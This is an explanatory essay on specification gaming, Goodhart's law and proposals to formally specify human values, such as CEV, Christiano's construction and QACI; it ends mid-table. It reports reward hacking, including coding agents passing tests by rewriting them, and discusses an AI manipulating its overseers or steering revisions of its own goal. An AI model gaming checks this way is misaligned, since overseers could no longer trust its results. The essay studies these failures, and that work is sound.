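# Formal Specification of Human Values and the Responses to Specification Gaming

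## What specification gaming and Goodhart's law are

Specification gaming happens when a system scores highly on the measure its designers gave it but fails to do what they wanted. The measure might be points in a video game, or a rating from a neural network trained on human judgements. Researchers usually call this *reward hacking* when the measure is a reward used in training. It is closely related to Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics that a measure stops tracking what it measured once someone makes it a target. One proposed remedy is to write a more formal specification of what people want. How much this can help depends on what happens to a specification when a system searches hard for ways to satisfy it.

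### The boat race

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. The company had trained an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of racing, and had put the game in an internal benchmark on that basis.

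The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It scored, on average, 20 percent more than human players, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track.

DeepMind (2020) explained the case as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is optimal unless they have a particular mathematical form (roughly, one in which a loop back to the starting point gives no net reward). The CoastRunners targets did not have that form, so circling was the better way to collect points. Nothing had malfunctioned, and a stronger learning algorithm would have found the lagoon sooner.

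### The terms

The *true objective*, V, is what the people setting the task want, whether or not anyone can write it down. The *proxy*, U, is the measurable or written stand-in that the system is told to maximise. In the boat race, V is finishing well and U is the score.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified if it doesn't rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. They reserve "reward hacking" for when optimisation exploits this mismatch, shifting a system towards outputs that score well on the proxy U at the expense of the true objective V. By these definitions nearly every practical proxy is misspecified, but many do no harm as long as nobody optimises for them.

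*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a system searches for high proxy scores. The simplest way to apply it is best-of-n sampling, which generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest U. Raising n raises the pressure. The candidates come from a *baseline policy*, a trusted or at least familiar policy from which optimisation starts. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each thing the system might do. For a language model, the baseline is usually the model as it was before this round of optimisation.

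The distance from the baseline offers another way to measure pressure. The usual choice is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler. If π₀ is the baseline policy and π the optimised one, then

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · log[ π(x) / π₀(x) ],

where the sum runs over everything the system might do. The divergence is zero when the policies are identical, and it grows as π puts weight on behaviour that was rare under π₀. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use an exact formula for best-of-n sampling: log n − (n − 1)/n. Taking the best of 1,000 candidates therefore moves a policy about 5.9 nats, and taking the best of 60,000 only about 10.

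KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much a policy has been optimized. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a comparable gain, so KL divergence should not be used to compare methods. A policy can also accumulate a large KL divergence through changes unrelated to the reward, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

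### From monetary targets to a general law

In the early 1970s, central banks began to target monetary aggregates, measures of how much money is in the economy, to control inflation. Each bank picked the aggregate that had shown the most stable relationship with nominal national income. By 1975, many of those relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account by the British economist Charles Goodhart that a central-banking blog reposted, acknowledges that the oil shock and the inflation of those years would have weakened some of them anyway. But Goodhart was struck that the relationships seemed to have weakened most for the aggregates that banks had chosen as targets.

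At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He later called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The account still suggests two mechanisms. People given a target change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities that set it want to be seen to succeed, so they may distort their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others.

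The familiar wording appeared more than twenty years later in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the spread of audits in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. This version spread because it applies to exam results and hospital waiting times as easily as to the money supply, but it doesn't explain why the measure fails.

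### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, supply the missing reasons. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure occurs whenever the proxy U correlates imperfectly with the goal V. Selecting for a high U selects partly for V and partly for the error between them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates will on average be less exceptional in ability than in height.

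*Extremal* failure occurs when selection reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Someone who had learned in ordinary weather how measured wind speed relates to storm damage would then misjudge the damage from the strongest winds, however good the ordinary data were.

The *causal* variant can occur without any uncertainty. Someone acts on the proxy directly, or on something connected to it, and the action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a teacher who changes pupils' grades raises the measure of learning without improving what pupils have learned.

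*Adversarial* failure involves another party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a story they treat as possibly legendary, about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. In the story, people bred cobras to collect the bounty, and the country ended up with more snakes than before.

The boat race fits the extremal description best. In ordinary human play, hitting targets and getting round the course go together. The agent's search went beyond ordinary play and found a way to hit targets without getting round the course.

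*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional case does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that their categories do not match the original discussion. Goodhart was writing about central banks, which faced people who reacted to the target. His later work with Hennessy, *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (2023), stays with that case and models a predictor trained on clean data and then used on people who can manipulate their own inputs at a cost. The wider scheme is still useful here because the mechanisms call for different remedies, and the regressional case turns out to be by far the mildest.

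### The regressional case in numbers

Suppose that U = V + E, where V and the error E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). If an option scores U = 3, what value of V should we expect it to have?

V and E have identical distributions and add up to 3, so by symmetry each accounts for half. The expected V is 1.5. When the variances differ, V's share of the score is its share of the total variance:

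E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

Gao and colleagues prove a slightly more general version. The true value (V) of an option that scores 3 averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so such an option is worse than the average option (V below 0) less than 2 percent of the time.

The score thus exaggerates by a factor of two, but picking the highest score is still right because expected V rises with U without limit. If every proxy failed only in this way, more optimisation would always bring designers more of what they wanted, though only half as much as the score indicated.

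Gao and colleagues used that prediction as a diagnostic. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the human with a large reward model (a neural network that scores a language model's answers), which they called the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimised against the smaller ones. The gold model served as an *independent judge*, a measure of the true objective on which the optimiser was not trained. As optimisation pressure increased, the gold score rose and then fell. Normally distributed, independent error cannot cause such a fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal failure. They give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimisation will lengthen answers past the point where this was true.

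The benign result also depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. In *heavy-tailed* error, extreme values are common enough to dominate the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same additive model and finds only a weak effect when the error is normal. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, U and V become negatively correlated among the top scores, so a higher score there is evidence of a worse option.

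### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a similar effect to the regressional one in decision analysis. Suppose someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value has been overestimated.

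In Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the average disappointment from choosing that option is also 0.85. It rises to about 2.0 with 30 worthless options and about 3.2 with 1,000. Disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, a pattern that remained after Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper replaced some faulty simulation results.

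Errors in estimates are more dangerous when they are unequal, because picking the highest estimate tends to select options whose estimates are least reliable. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates that are off by about $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with estimates that are off by about $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the five bad ones roughly nine times in ten.

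Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. They start from a prior expectation of how good options tend to be and adjust each estimate towards it, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. In the normal example above, this turns a score of 3 into an estimate of 1.5. The adjustment doesn't change the ranking when all the estimates are equally noisy, but it changes the choice in Arbital's example because it discounts the noisy estimates much more than the precise ones. *Embedded Agency* accordingly rates regressional failure as the easiest kind to overcome, and extremal failure as harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is sudden.

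Arbital objects that the correction needs an accurate prior and accurate estimates of the noise. If either contains a large flaw, a wide enough search will find and exploit it. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "Goodhart's Curse" for this combination of the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law. An optimiser can end up where U exceeds V without any ill will, just by looking for very high values of U, and a more capable optimiser looks in more places.

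### Three senses of "formal specification"

People who propose a formal specification of human values may have quite different things in mind.

The simplest kind of objective is one written by hand, such as a formula, a scoring rule or a list of constraints. The CoastRunners score is an example. Whoever writes such an objective can read every term, which in principle makes mistakes easier to find, but it contains only what somebody thought to include. Theorems on incomplete objectives show how much harm the omissions can do.

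A more ambitious proposal is to write down a procedure that refers to human judgement and let the system discover the content. Arbital's example defines the target in some formal way by reference to human brains, so that a system can start out ignorant of the target and improve its estimate as it learns. Learning closes the gap between the estimate and the target, but not any gap between the target and V. In Arbital's deliberately grim version, the system understands its specification perfectly and finds that feeding people heroin satisfies it best, on the grounds that heroin is what human brains most want.

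Developers train a learned reward model to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. The model is as definite a specification as the game score, though much harder to read because nobody writes down its criteria. Once training stops, it is a fixed function that takes in an answer and returns a number, so Gao and colleagues treat it as a static proxy. Collecting fresh judgements and retraining helps, but each round produces another fixed function that developers then optimise against.

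Wang and colleagues extend the point to AI judges and to programs that check answers automatically. A suite of software tests is as exact as a specification gets, yet coding agents have passed such tests without doing the work, for instance by rewriting them. An exact specification determines the score, but it doesn't guarantee that high scores go with high V in the cases a search will reach. This problem arises whether the specification is a hand-written formula, a pointer to human judgement or a trained network.

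### A running illustration

An invented example lets us compare the responses to this problem using the same numbers. A system must choose one of 1,000 plans. For 999 of them, the proxy equals the true value (U = V), and the values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The remaining plan is flawed, with a proxy score of 20 and a true value of −100.

The baseline policy picks a plan at random. Its average true value is (999 × 5 − 100) / 1,000, or about 4.9. A maximiser takes the plan with the highest U and gets −100 every time. Best-of-n sampling lies between these extremes. Here it means drawing n plans at random (allowing repeats) and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

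| Plans drawn | Distance from baseline (nats) | Chance of drawing the flawed plan | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the baseline) | 0 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0% | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 10.9 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 16.3 | −60 |
| Maximiser | 6.9 | 100% | 20 | −100 |

The proxy score rises throughout the table. The true value rises until around nine draws and then collapses, as the gold scores did in Gao and colleagues' study. Someone who checked 100 randomly chosen plans by hand to test the proxy would miss the flawed one about nine times in ten, and would then report that the proxy was perfect.

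The example makes the problem easier to see than it is in reality, because the last column shows V. It also makes the problem more severe, because all the error is in a single plan and the loss is very large. The numbers are arbitrary, and a milder flaw would move the peak further down the table.

Any response to specification gaming must keep the true objective, V, from falling as the optimiser grows stronger and exploits the proxy's errors. Improvement over the baseline at one level of pressure is not enough. Best-of-10 sampling scores 8.0 against the baseline's 4.9 and would look like a success in a trial that ended there, but past about 45 draws the same method does worse than picking a plan at random.

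## Choosing what a formal specification of values should refer to

If a specification agreed with the true objective everywhere, a stronger search would do no harm, because the plan with the highest score would also be the best one. Anyone who wants to write such a specification first has to decide what it should refer to. It could list the things people value, define values indirectly as whatever people would conclude under ideal conditions for reflection, or leave a system to infer values from people's behaviour.

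### Listing what matters

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), tests the idea of a list on an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. The device has no intelligence and takes no instructions in English. The user's mother is in a burning building, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, an outcome that scores very well because the proxy was her distance from the building.

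The user could rule out explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. Each patch records a judgement about one possible outcome, and there are far too many outcomes to cover this way. Asking for her to be alive isn't enough either, because the user also cares whether she is burned or traumatised and whether the family dog dies in the rescue, and would trade these off differently in different circumstances. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". On this view, all these judgements have a finite description, but not a short one. Writers on AI alignment call this claim the *complexity of value*.

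In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says the essay is about how much information has to get into the objective that a system pursues, not what an AI can understand or predict. He is replying to some readers who think the essay is refuted because language models can now explain why blowing up the building is a bad rescue. Good language models do make a long description of human values easier to obtain, but a system that optimises against that description is again optimising a learned proxy.

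The story also depends on strong optimisation. Suppose that, without the device, a firefighter has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the mother out, and an explosion has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of throwing her out. If the pump accepted any outcome with her outside, a rescue would still be 100,000 times more likely than an explosion. The explosion becomes more likely only if the scoring rule gives it over 100,000 times as much weight for the extra distance. An incomplete list can therefore be fairly safe under weak optimisation.

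*Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay also by Yudkowsky, makes the stronger claim that a single omission can ruin an otherwise complete list. In its main example, a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discoveries, might settle for the feeling. Yudkowsky says that only some omissions are this bad, and that the full defence of the claim rests on many earlier posts.

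One objection is that a taste for novelty isn't an arbitrary human quirk, since any capable agent gains from exploring. The essay anticipates this, arguing that an efficient maximiser explores only while exploring helps it find better options and then exploits the best one it has found, whereas people keep wanting new things for their own sake. That seems right, but the argument is a thought experiment about unlimited optimisation, and it gives no way to tell which omissions are fatal.

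### Coherent extrapolated volition

If nobody can write the list, a specification might instead describe how to find it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for this is *indirect normativity*, which EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values by reference to, for example, what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts it as a one-line definition, in which the utility of a world w is

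U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his *volition* is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The target is what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and had matured together for longer.

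Yudkowsky tries to measure how extrapolation can go wrong with three quantities that he admits are ad hoc. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

The system acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, taking into account how strong and clear those wishes are. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the system shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it may have reason to stop anyone from destroying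 it. When the extrapolated wishes become too unpredictable or contradictory, the system should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down.

These are sensible precautions against an overconfident optimiser, but they aren't a formal specification. Yudkowsky says that writing the extrapolation as an ordinary program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" and expects a general AI to learn how to do it. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this difficulty as one of two main problems with CEV, the other being that human values may not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately after it was published, because his essay had confused CEV as a starting procedure with CEV as a description of a good place to live.

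The convergence problem may be worse than simple disagreement. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, including the status games they play, and that some people may want to keep their current views rather than reflect further. CEV extrapolates people as they wish to be extrapolated, so it would have to respect that wish to some degree.

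Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, question whether human preferences are the right target, given that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. CEV partly answers this objection. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill a man out of hatred but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so his extrapolated wishes don't include the murder. A contented sadist has no such hope, so CEV has to rely on everyone else's objections to outweigh the sadist's wishes.

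### Christiano's construction

Eight years later, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano formalized indirect normativity in nearly mathematical terms. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claims that the proposal is, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that pursuing it without caveats would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He says it is not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

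*formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary post and the discussion under it, supplies the main parts:

1. Researchers choose a person and record a large amount of data about that person's brain, for instance by neuroimaging.
2. They define H as the model that a brute-force search would find to explain the data. H is a mathematical function that behaves as the person's brain would.
3. They define T as an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, which H can use. A standard mathematical model of a computer would do, or a version of the programming language Python that never runs out of memory.
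4. H works inside T for as long as it needs. It might create a pleasant place to work, add copies of itself and of other people, simulate whole worlds, and study what would be good. Eventually it outputs a number.
5. U is that number, and the AI tries to make it as high as possible.

Nobody ever runs the process that defines U. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute. The AI only has to form reasonable beliefs about U. For example, it might work out that torturing people would lower U, since almost any human given time to think would say so.

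An AI could raise U even though mathematics has already fixed its value, because the people inside T can simulate our world, including the AI, and base U on what they find. The AI's choice is then part of the calculation, and a suitable decision theory would let the AI treat different choices as corresponding to different values of U.

The brain data is the only thing anyone has to locate in the physical world. Steps 2 to 5 are pure definition, which is the construction's great attraction, but this also makes the whole construction depend on whether the search in step 2 picks out the right person.

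*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) examines definitions of the form "the simplest program that fits these observations". The simplest program might model something other than the intended brain, including something that another agent controls. That agent could make the program match every recorded observation and then, once the definition relied on it, output whatever suited the agent's aims. This is a form of adversarial Goodhart that arises in the definition itself, before the AI starts optimising. Changing the measure of simplicity might block some routes to this failure, but Christiano found no general fix.

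A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation* raised a further problem by suggesting that the brain data be replaced with a cryptographic hash, a short scrambled code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. If the definition first searches for the data behind the hash, it picks out exactly the same U. But an AI that couldn't break the code could not learn from the definition that torture is bad, so a goal can be perfectly precise and still give the system no guidance. Christiano had argued that an AI that couldn't do such reasoning itself could borrow the models that people already have of one another, or ask people directly. The commenter doubted both, because the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow those models, and people could hardly answer its questions about torture without knowing how to define torture formally.

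The AI might also influence the people who define its goal. If they simulate it while deciding what to output, it could try to get them to choose something easy to maximise. They could refuse to run the AI until they understood it well enough, but they would probably have to reason about it eventually to control it in detail.

A person alone with unlimited computing power might lose themselves in simulated pleasures or become resentful. Christiano conceded that a person who realised they were hypothetical might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. They could even decide that the AI should serve the simulated people instead of the living ones. U would then differ from V even though the specification was working exactly as written.

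Christiano says in the summary that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that specifying them precisely lets people state concrete objections. I think the discussion supports this, because the objections above are far more specific than any that can be made against CEV.

### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

Tamsin Leake of Orthogonal, a research organisation, proposed a way to avoid modelling a brain from scans. In *question-answer counterfactual intervals* (QACI), a real person receives a file containing a question, works on it for a set period, and saves an answer. The AI's goal refers to what the answer file would have contained if the question had been different. One interval is too short to settle what is good, but the answer can include a new question for another hypothetical interval, and a long chain of intervals could carry out the kind of reflection that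 CEV describes. *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* therefore treats QACI as a possible implementation of CEV.

The hard part is specifying mathematically where the two files are, which Leake calls the *blob location* problem. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* starts from a complete mathematical description of a possible world. A "carver" function splits that world into a piece of data and everything else. It also returns a rule for finding the matching data in other worlds and a rule for putting different data in its place. The answer to a new question is whatever the answer file contains once the new question replaces the original question file.

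In most other worlds the carver's rule would return meaningless results. The hope is that it works often enough, for question and answer together, to give a signal distinguishable from the noise. Leake and Persson later wrote out the full mathematics in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* and believed they had filled in most of the critical details.

An adversary's garbage would not be random, so it can't be expected to average out as random garbage may well do. Someone who planted copies of the question file where the carver would find them could supply the answers in the person's place. Christiano described this hazard in 2011. Even if the carver never fails, QACI only returns what one person would answer, so if that person wanted to fill the universe with diamonds, the system would do that.

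### Inferring values from behaviour

Both constructions need someone to reflect on the system's behalf. *Inverse reinforcement learning* avoids this by inferring a reward function that would explain what people do. But people's behaviour reflects their mistakes as well as what they want.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They split a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. If π is everything the person would do in every situation, an observer learns only that

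p(R) = π.

Any reward function R satisfies this equation when paired with a planner that ignores R and always produces π. More data can't help, because this is true even for an observer who knows π completely.

As a small example, take someone who chooses between cake and fruit every evening and always takes the cake.

| How they choose | What they want | What they take | What a helper should bring |
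|---|---|---|---|
| They take what they want most | Cake | Cake | Cake |
| They take what they want least | Fruit | Cake | Fruit |
| They take cake whatever they want | Nothing in particular | Cake | Either |
| They usually take what they want most, but give in to sugar | Fruit | Cake | Fruit |

All four explanations fit the behaviour perfectly. Scientists often break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution was to show that this doesn't work here. The explanations in the first three rows are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour. The last may well be true, but it is longer because it also has to include where the person goes wrong, so someone who relied on simplicity would tend to reject it.

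Asking the person what they want only produces more behaviour to explain. If they say "I wish I'd had the fruit", they may mean it, but a planner that makes people say false things about their wishes would also explain the remark. To count it as evidence, an observer has to assume that regret is some evidence of what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, one that no observation could establish.

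The natural reply is that modest assumptions of this sort may be enough. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions. If we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, and that what they say calmly counts for more than what they do when tempted, we can rule out the second and third rows. Regret about the cake would then favour the fourth row over the first.

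I find this convincing against the absurd explanations, which we can rule out without solving the philosophy of rationality. It is less reassuring about small errors. An observer who underestimates temptation will mistake some weaknesses for wants, and a strong optimiser will then cater to them. Inverse reward design and assistance games have the same problem, because both rest on assumptions about how people choose.

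### Is there a true objective to specify?

All the proposals so far have assumed that there is a right answer to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes how widespread this assumption is. Inverse reinforcement learning, training on human feedback and direct preference optimisation (which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model) all assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

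Charlie Steiner, who has written a series of posts on Goodhart's law, denies that humans have a single set of true values for a proxy to approximate. Humans are physical systems that behave like agents only under some conditions. To infer a person's values, somebody has to decide which physical system counts as the person and in what circumstances to study it. They also need rules for drawing inferences, for settling conflicts between what the person says at different times, and for extending the results to new situations. Different choices give different values, and nothing in the physics makes one set of choices correct. If that is right, we can't explain a proxy's failure by saying that it differs from the person's true values, because no single set of true values exists. Steiner would rather compare ways of modelling people with one another than with a fixed standard.

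One reader of the series objected that most of this shows that V is hard to infer, not that V doesn't exist. That is fair, although Steiner was mainly criticising the naive picture in which a human has a utility function that an AI can match or miss. The same reader argued more convincingly that Goodhart's law is a kind of impossibility result, and that such results are stronger when they hold under assumptions more favourable to the other side. If optimising a proxy fails even when true values exist, the task is unlikely to be easier without them.

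Another, simpler answer to Steiner's objection is that people can disagree about how good most outcomes are and still agree on which are disasters. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, one reading of the users' values might put a certain plan at 6 and another at 7, but no sensible reading would rank the flawed plan above the rest. V can therefore be vague in the middle of the range and still be definite enough to show that the maximiser failed. The objection does apply to anyone who hopes to find the single best plan. A safer aim would be a plan that does acceptably well on every reasonable reading, even if it comes first on none of them.

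### The Specification Trap

Austin Spizzirri's objection is broader. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, combines three older philosophical problems.

Facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to happen, a problem known as the *is-ought gap* that goes back to David Hume. A recorded preference for one answer over another looks the same whether the person was expressing a deep commitment, following a passing whim, or misreading the question.

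*Value pluralism*, which Spizzirri takes from Isaiah Berlin, is the view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common scale. A utility function puts every outcome on one scale, so it can't represent such values completely.

The *frame problem* began as a puzzle about how a system can tell what changes and what stays the same when it acts. In Spizzirri's extended version, a fixed description of values will stop fitting because the system changes the world it was written for. Suppose an assistant must get explicit consent before it does anything important. Over time, its users come to trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused. Whoever wrote the rule did not have such a relationship in mind, and the rule provides no way to detect the problem.

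Spizzirri argues that the usual remedies interfere with each other. Learning values from data works only if the data converge, which pluralism makes unlikely. Weighing plural values against each other requires moral grounds that data can't provide. Any solution to either problem becomes outdated when the concepts change.

The earlier version concluded that no method of optimising towards a formal statement of values could, by itself, produce robust alignment. The April 2026 revision limits this to *closed* specifications, where both the objective and the concepts used to interpret it stay fixed while the system runs. Under this definition, frequent retraining doesn't make a specification open, because each round only fixes a new target. Spizzirri also accepts that closed specifications, with monitoring and containment, are suitable for systems that people use as tools, and applies the argument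 only to autonomous systems.

The is-ought gap seems to me the weakest of the three parts. Designers can state a moral premise, such as "do what these people would endorse on reflection", instead of deriving one from data, and then use data to fill in the rest. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* goes further and proposes that this is what "right" means, which would leave no gap. Metaethicists dispute that view, but the engineering doesn't depend on it. Spizzirri answers that data can't justify the choice of premise. That is true, but data can't justify the choice to build an open system either.

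Pluralism doesn't favour open specifications much either. Spizzirri concedes that an open system still has to act, and therefore has to settle conflicts between values. The proposed advantage is that it would settle them case by case and could revise its decisions later. If two options are incommensurable, choosing either one is not a failure. The more practical worry is that a single system might settle the same conflict the same way millions of times, always disadvantaging the same people.

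The frame problem is much harder to dismiss, because it resembles extremal Goodhart and the system itself creates the unfamiliar conditions. The best reply is to specify a procedure that can revise its own concepts. CEV already included this. Yudkowsky allowed the extrapolation to rewrite or replace itself entirely, and wrote on a mailing list that humanity's extrapolated volition might choose to write something other than an AI. Spizzirri's objection to a similar proposal is that someone still has to specify the procedure, and that philosophers disagree about which one to use. But a starting procedure only has to be good enough to find and repair its own mistakes, which is a weaker requirement than being right at the outset, though nobody has shown how to check that a given procedure meets it.

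Armstrong has worked on a narrower version of the problem. The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses how an AI might sensibly extend a concept when its picture of the world changes, as physicists did with "mass" after special relativity. A method that did this reliably for "consent" would solve much of the problem in Spizzirri's example.

Openness is also risky, because a system that can help revise its objective can steer the revision in its own favor. Spizzirri lists manipulation among the risks and admits that the arrangements for monitoring an open system are themselves a specification, which could become closed.

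*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), a self-described highly speculative proposal, would fix a constitutional mechanism that protects the people and institutions needed for moral inquiry to continue, along with a minimum level of welfare for existing beings whose interests count morally. It would leave the final account of the good open. This leaves less to specify than a complete morality, but somebody would still have to define the minimum level of welfare, and a strong optimiser could look for easy ways to satisfy that definition.

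## Estimating the harm from what the specification leaves out

Any specification of human values will leave something out. Several theorems estimate how much harm the omissions cause when a strong optimiser pursues the specification. Most of the conclusions are bleak, but they rest on different assumptions, and in some cases the assumptions almost guarantee the conclusion.

### Unmentioned features fall to their minimum

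In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world as a list of features, each a number that people would like to be higher. The true objective V depends on all the features, but the proxy U depends on only some. Resources are limited, so the model excludes any state where a cost function C, which rises with every feature, exceeds a limit. Each feature also has a lower bound. The system moves the world through the allowed states towards the highest U it can reach.

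If this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from U ends up at its lower bound. Suppose one of these features were still above its lower bound. The system could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing U, and spend them on a feature included in U. This would raise U, so the state can't have been the best one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. V is highest, at 20, when each feature is 5. If the designers maximise only revenue plus engagement, and no feature can go below zero, diversity and well-being fall to zero while the other two rise to about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. A service that started at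 17 might gain for a while but would end up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of features as the proxy, and V eventually fell below its starting level each time.

The proof requires C to increase with every feature, so that any loss of well-being frees resources the system can use. In a real service, the features might support each other, since people leave communities that make them miserable. A system maximising revenue would then have a reason to keep well-being above its minimum, and the theorem wouldn't apply. It does apply to anything that competes with the proxy for money, time or attention, including much of what people care about.

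### When the loss outweighs the gain

A feature at its minimum isn't always a disaster. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which x + y can be at most 5, V = x + 2y and U = y. If neither feature can go below zero, maximising U takes x to 0 and y to 5, which also maximises V.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such cases with a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. It requires that, for every level v, the set of states within the resource constraint that are at least as good as v is closed and bounded when the lower bounds are ignored. Loosely, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction must reach a state that either exceeds the resource constraint or is worse than v. The example with x + 2y violates this condition, because someone could keep improving the state forever by trading x for y. Cases with diminishing returns tend to satisfy it.

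Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness is equivalent to the following claim about harm. For any incomplete proxy, any feature the proxy omits and any level of V, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually push V to that level or below if the feature's lower bound is low enough.

Neth tests the condition on a small example. There are two features, x and y, neither of which can go below zero. V = x + y, U = x, and the limit on resources is

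2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best state has both features at about 3.32, which gives V = 6.64. A system that maximises U instead takes y to zero and spends the remaining 19 units of resources on x, which reaches log₂ 19, or about 4.25. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3) and the system uses up spare resources before it takes any from y:

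| Stage | x (the proxy) | y | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
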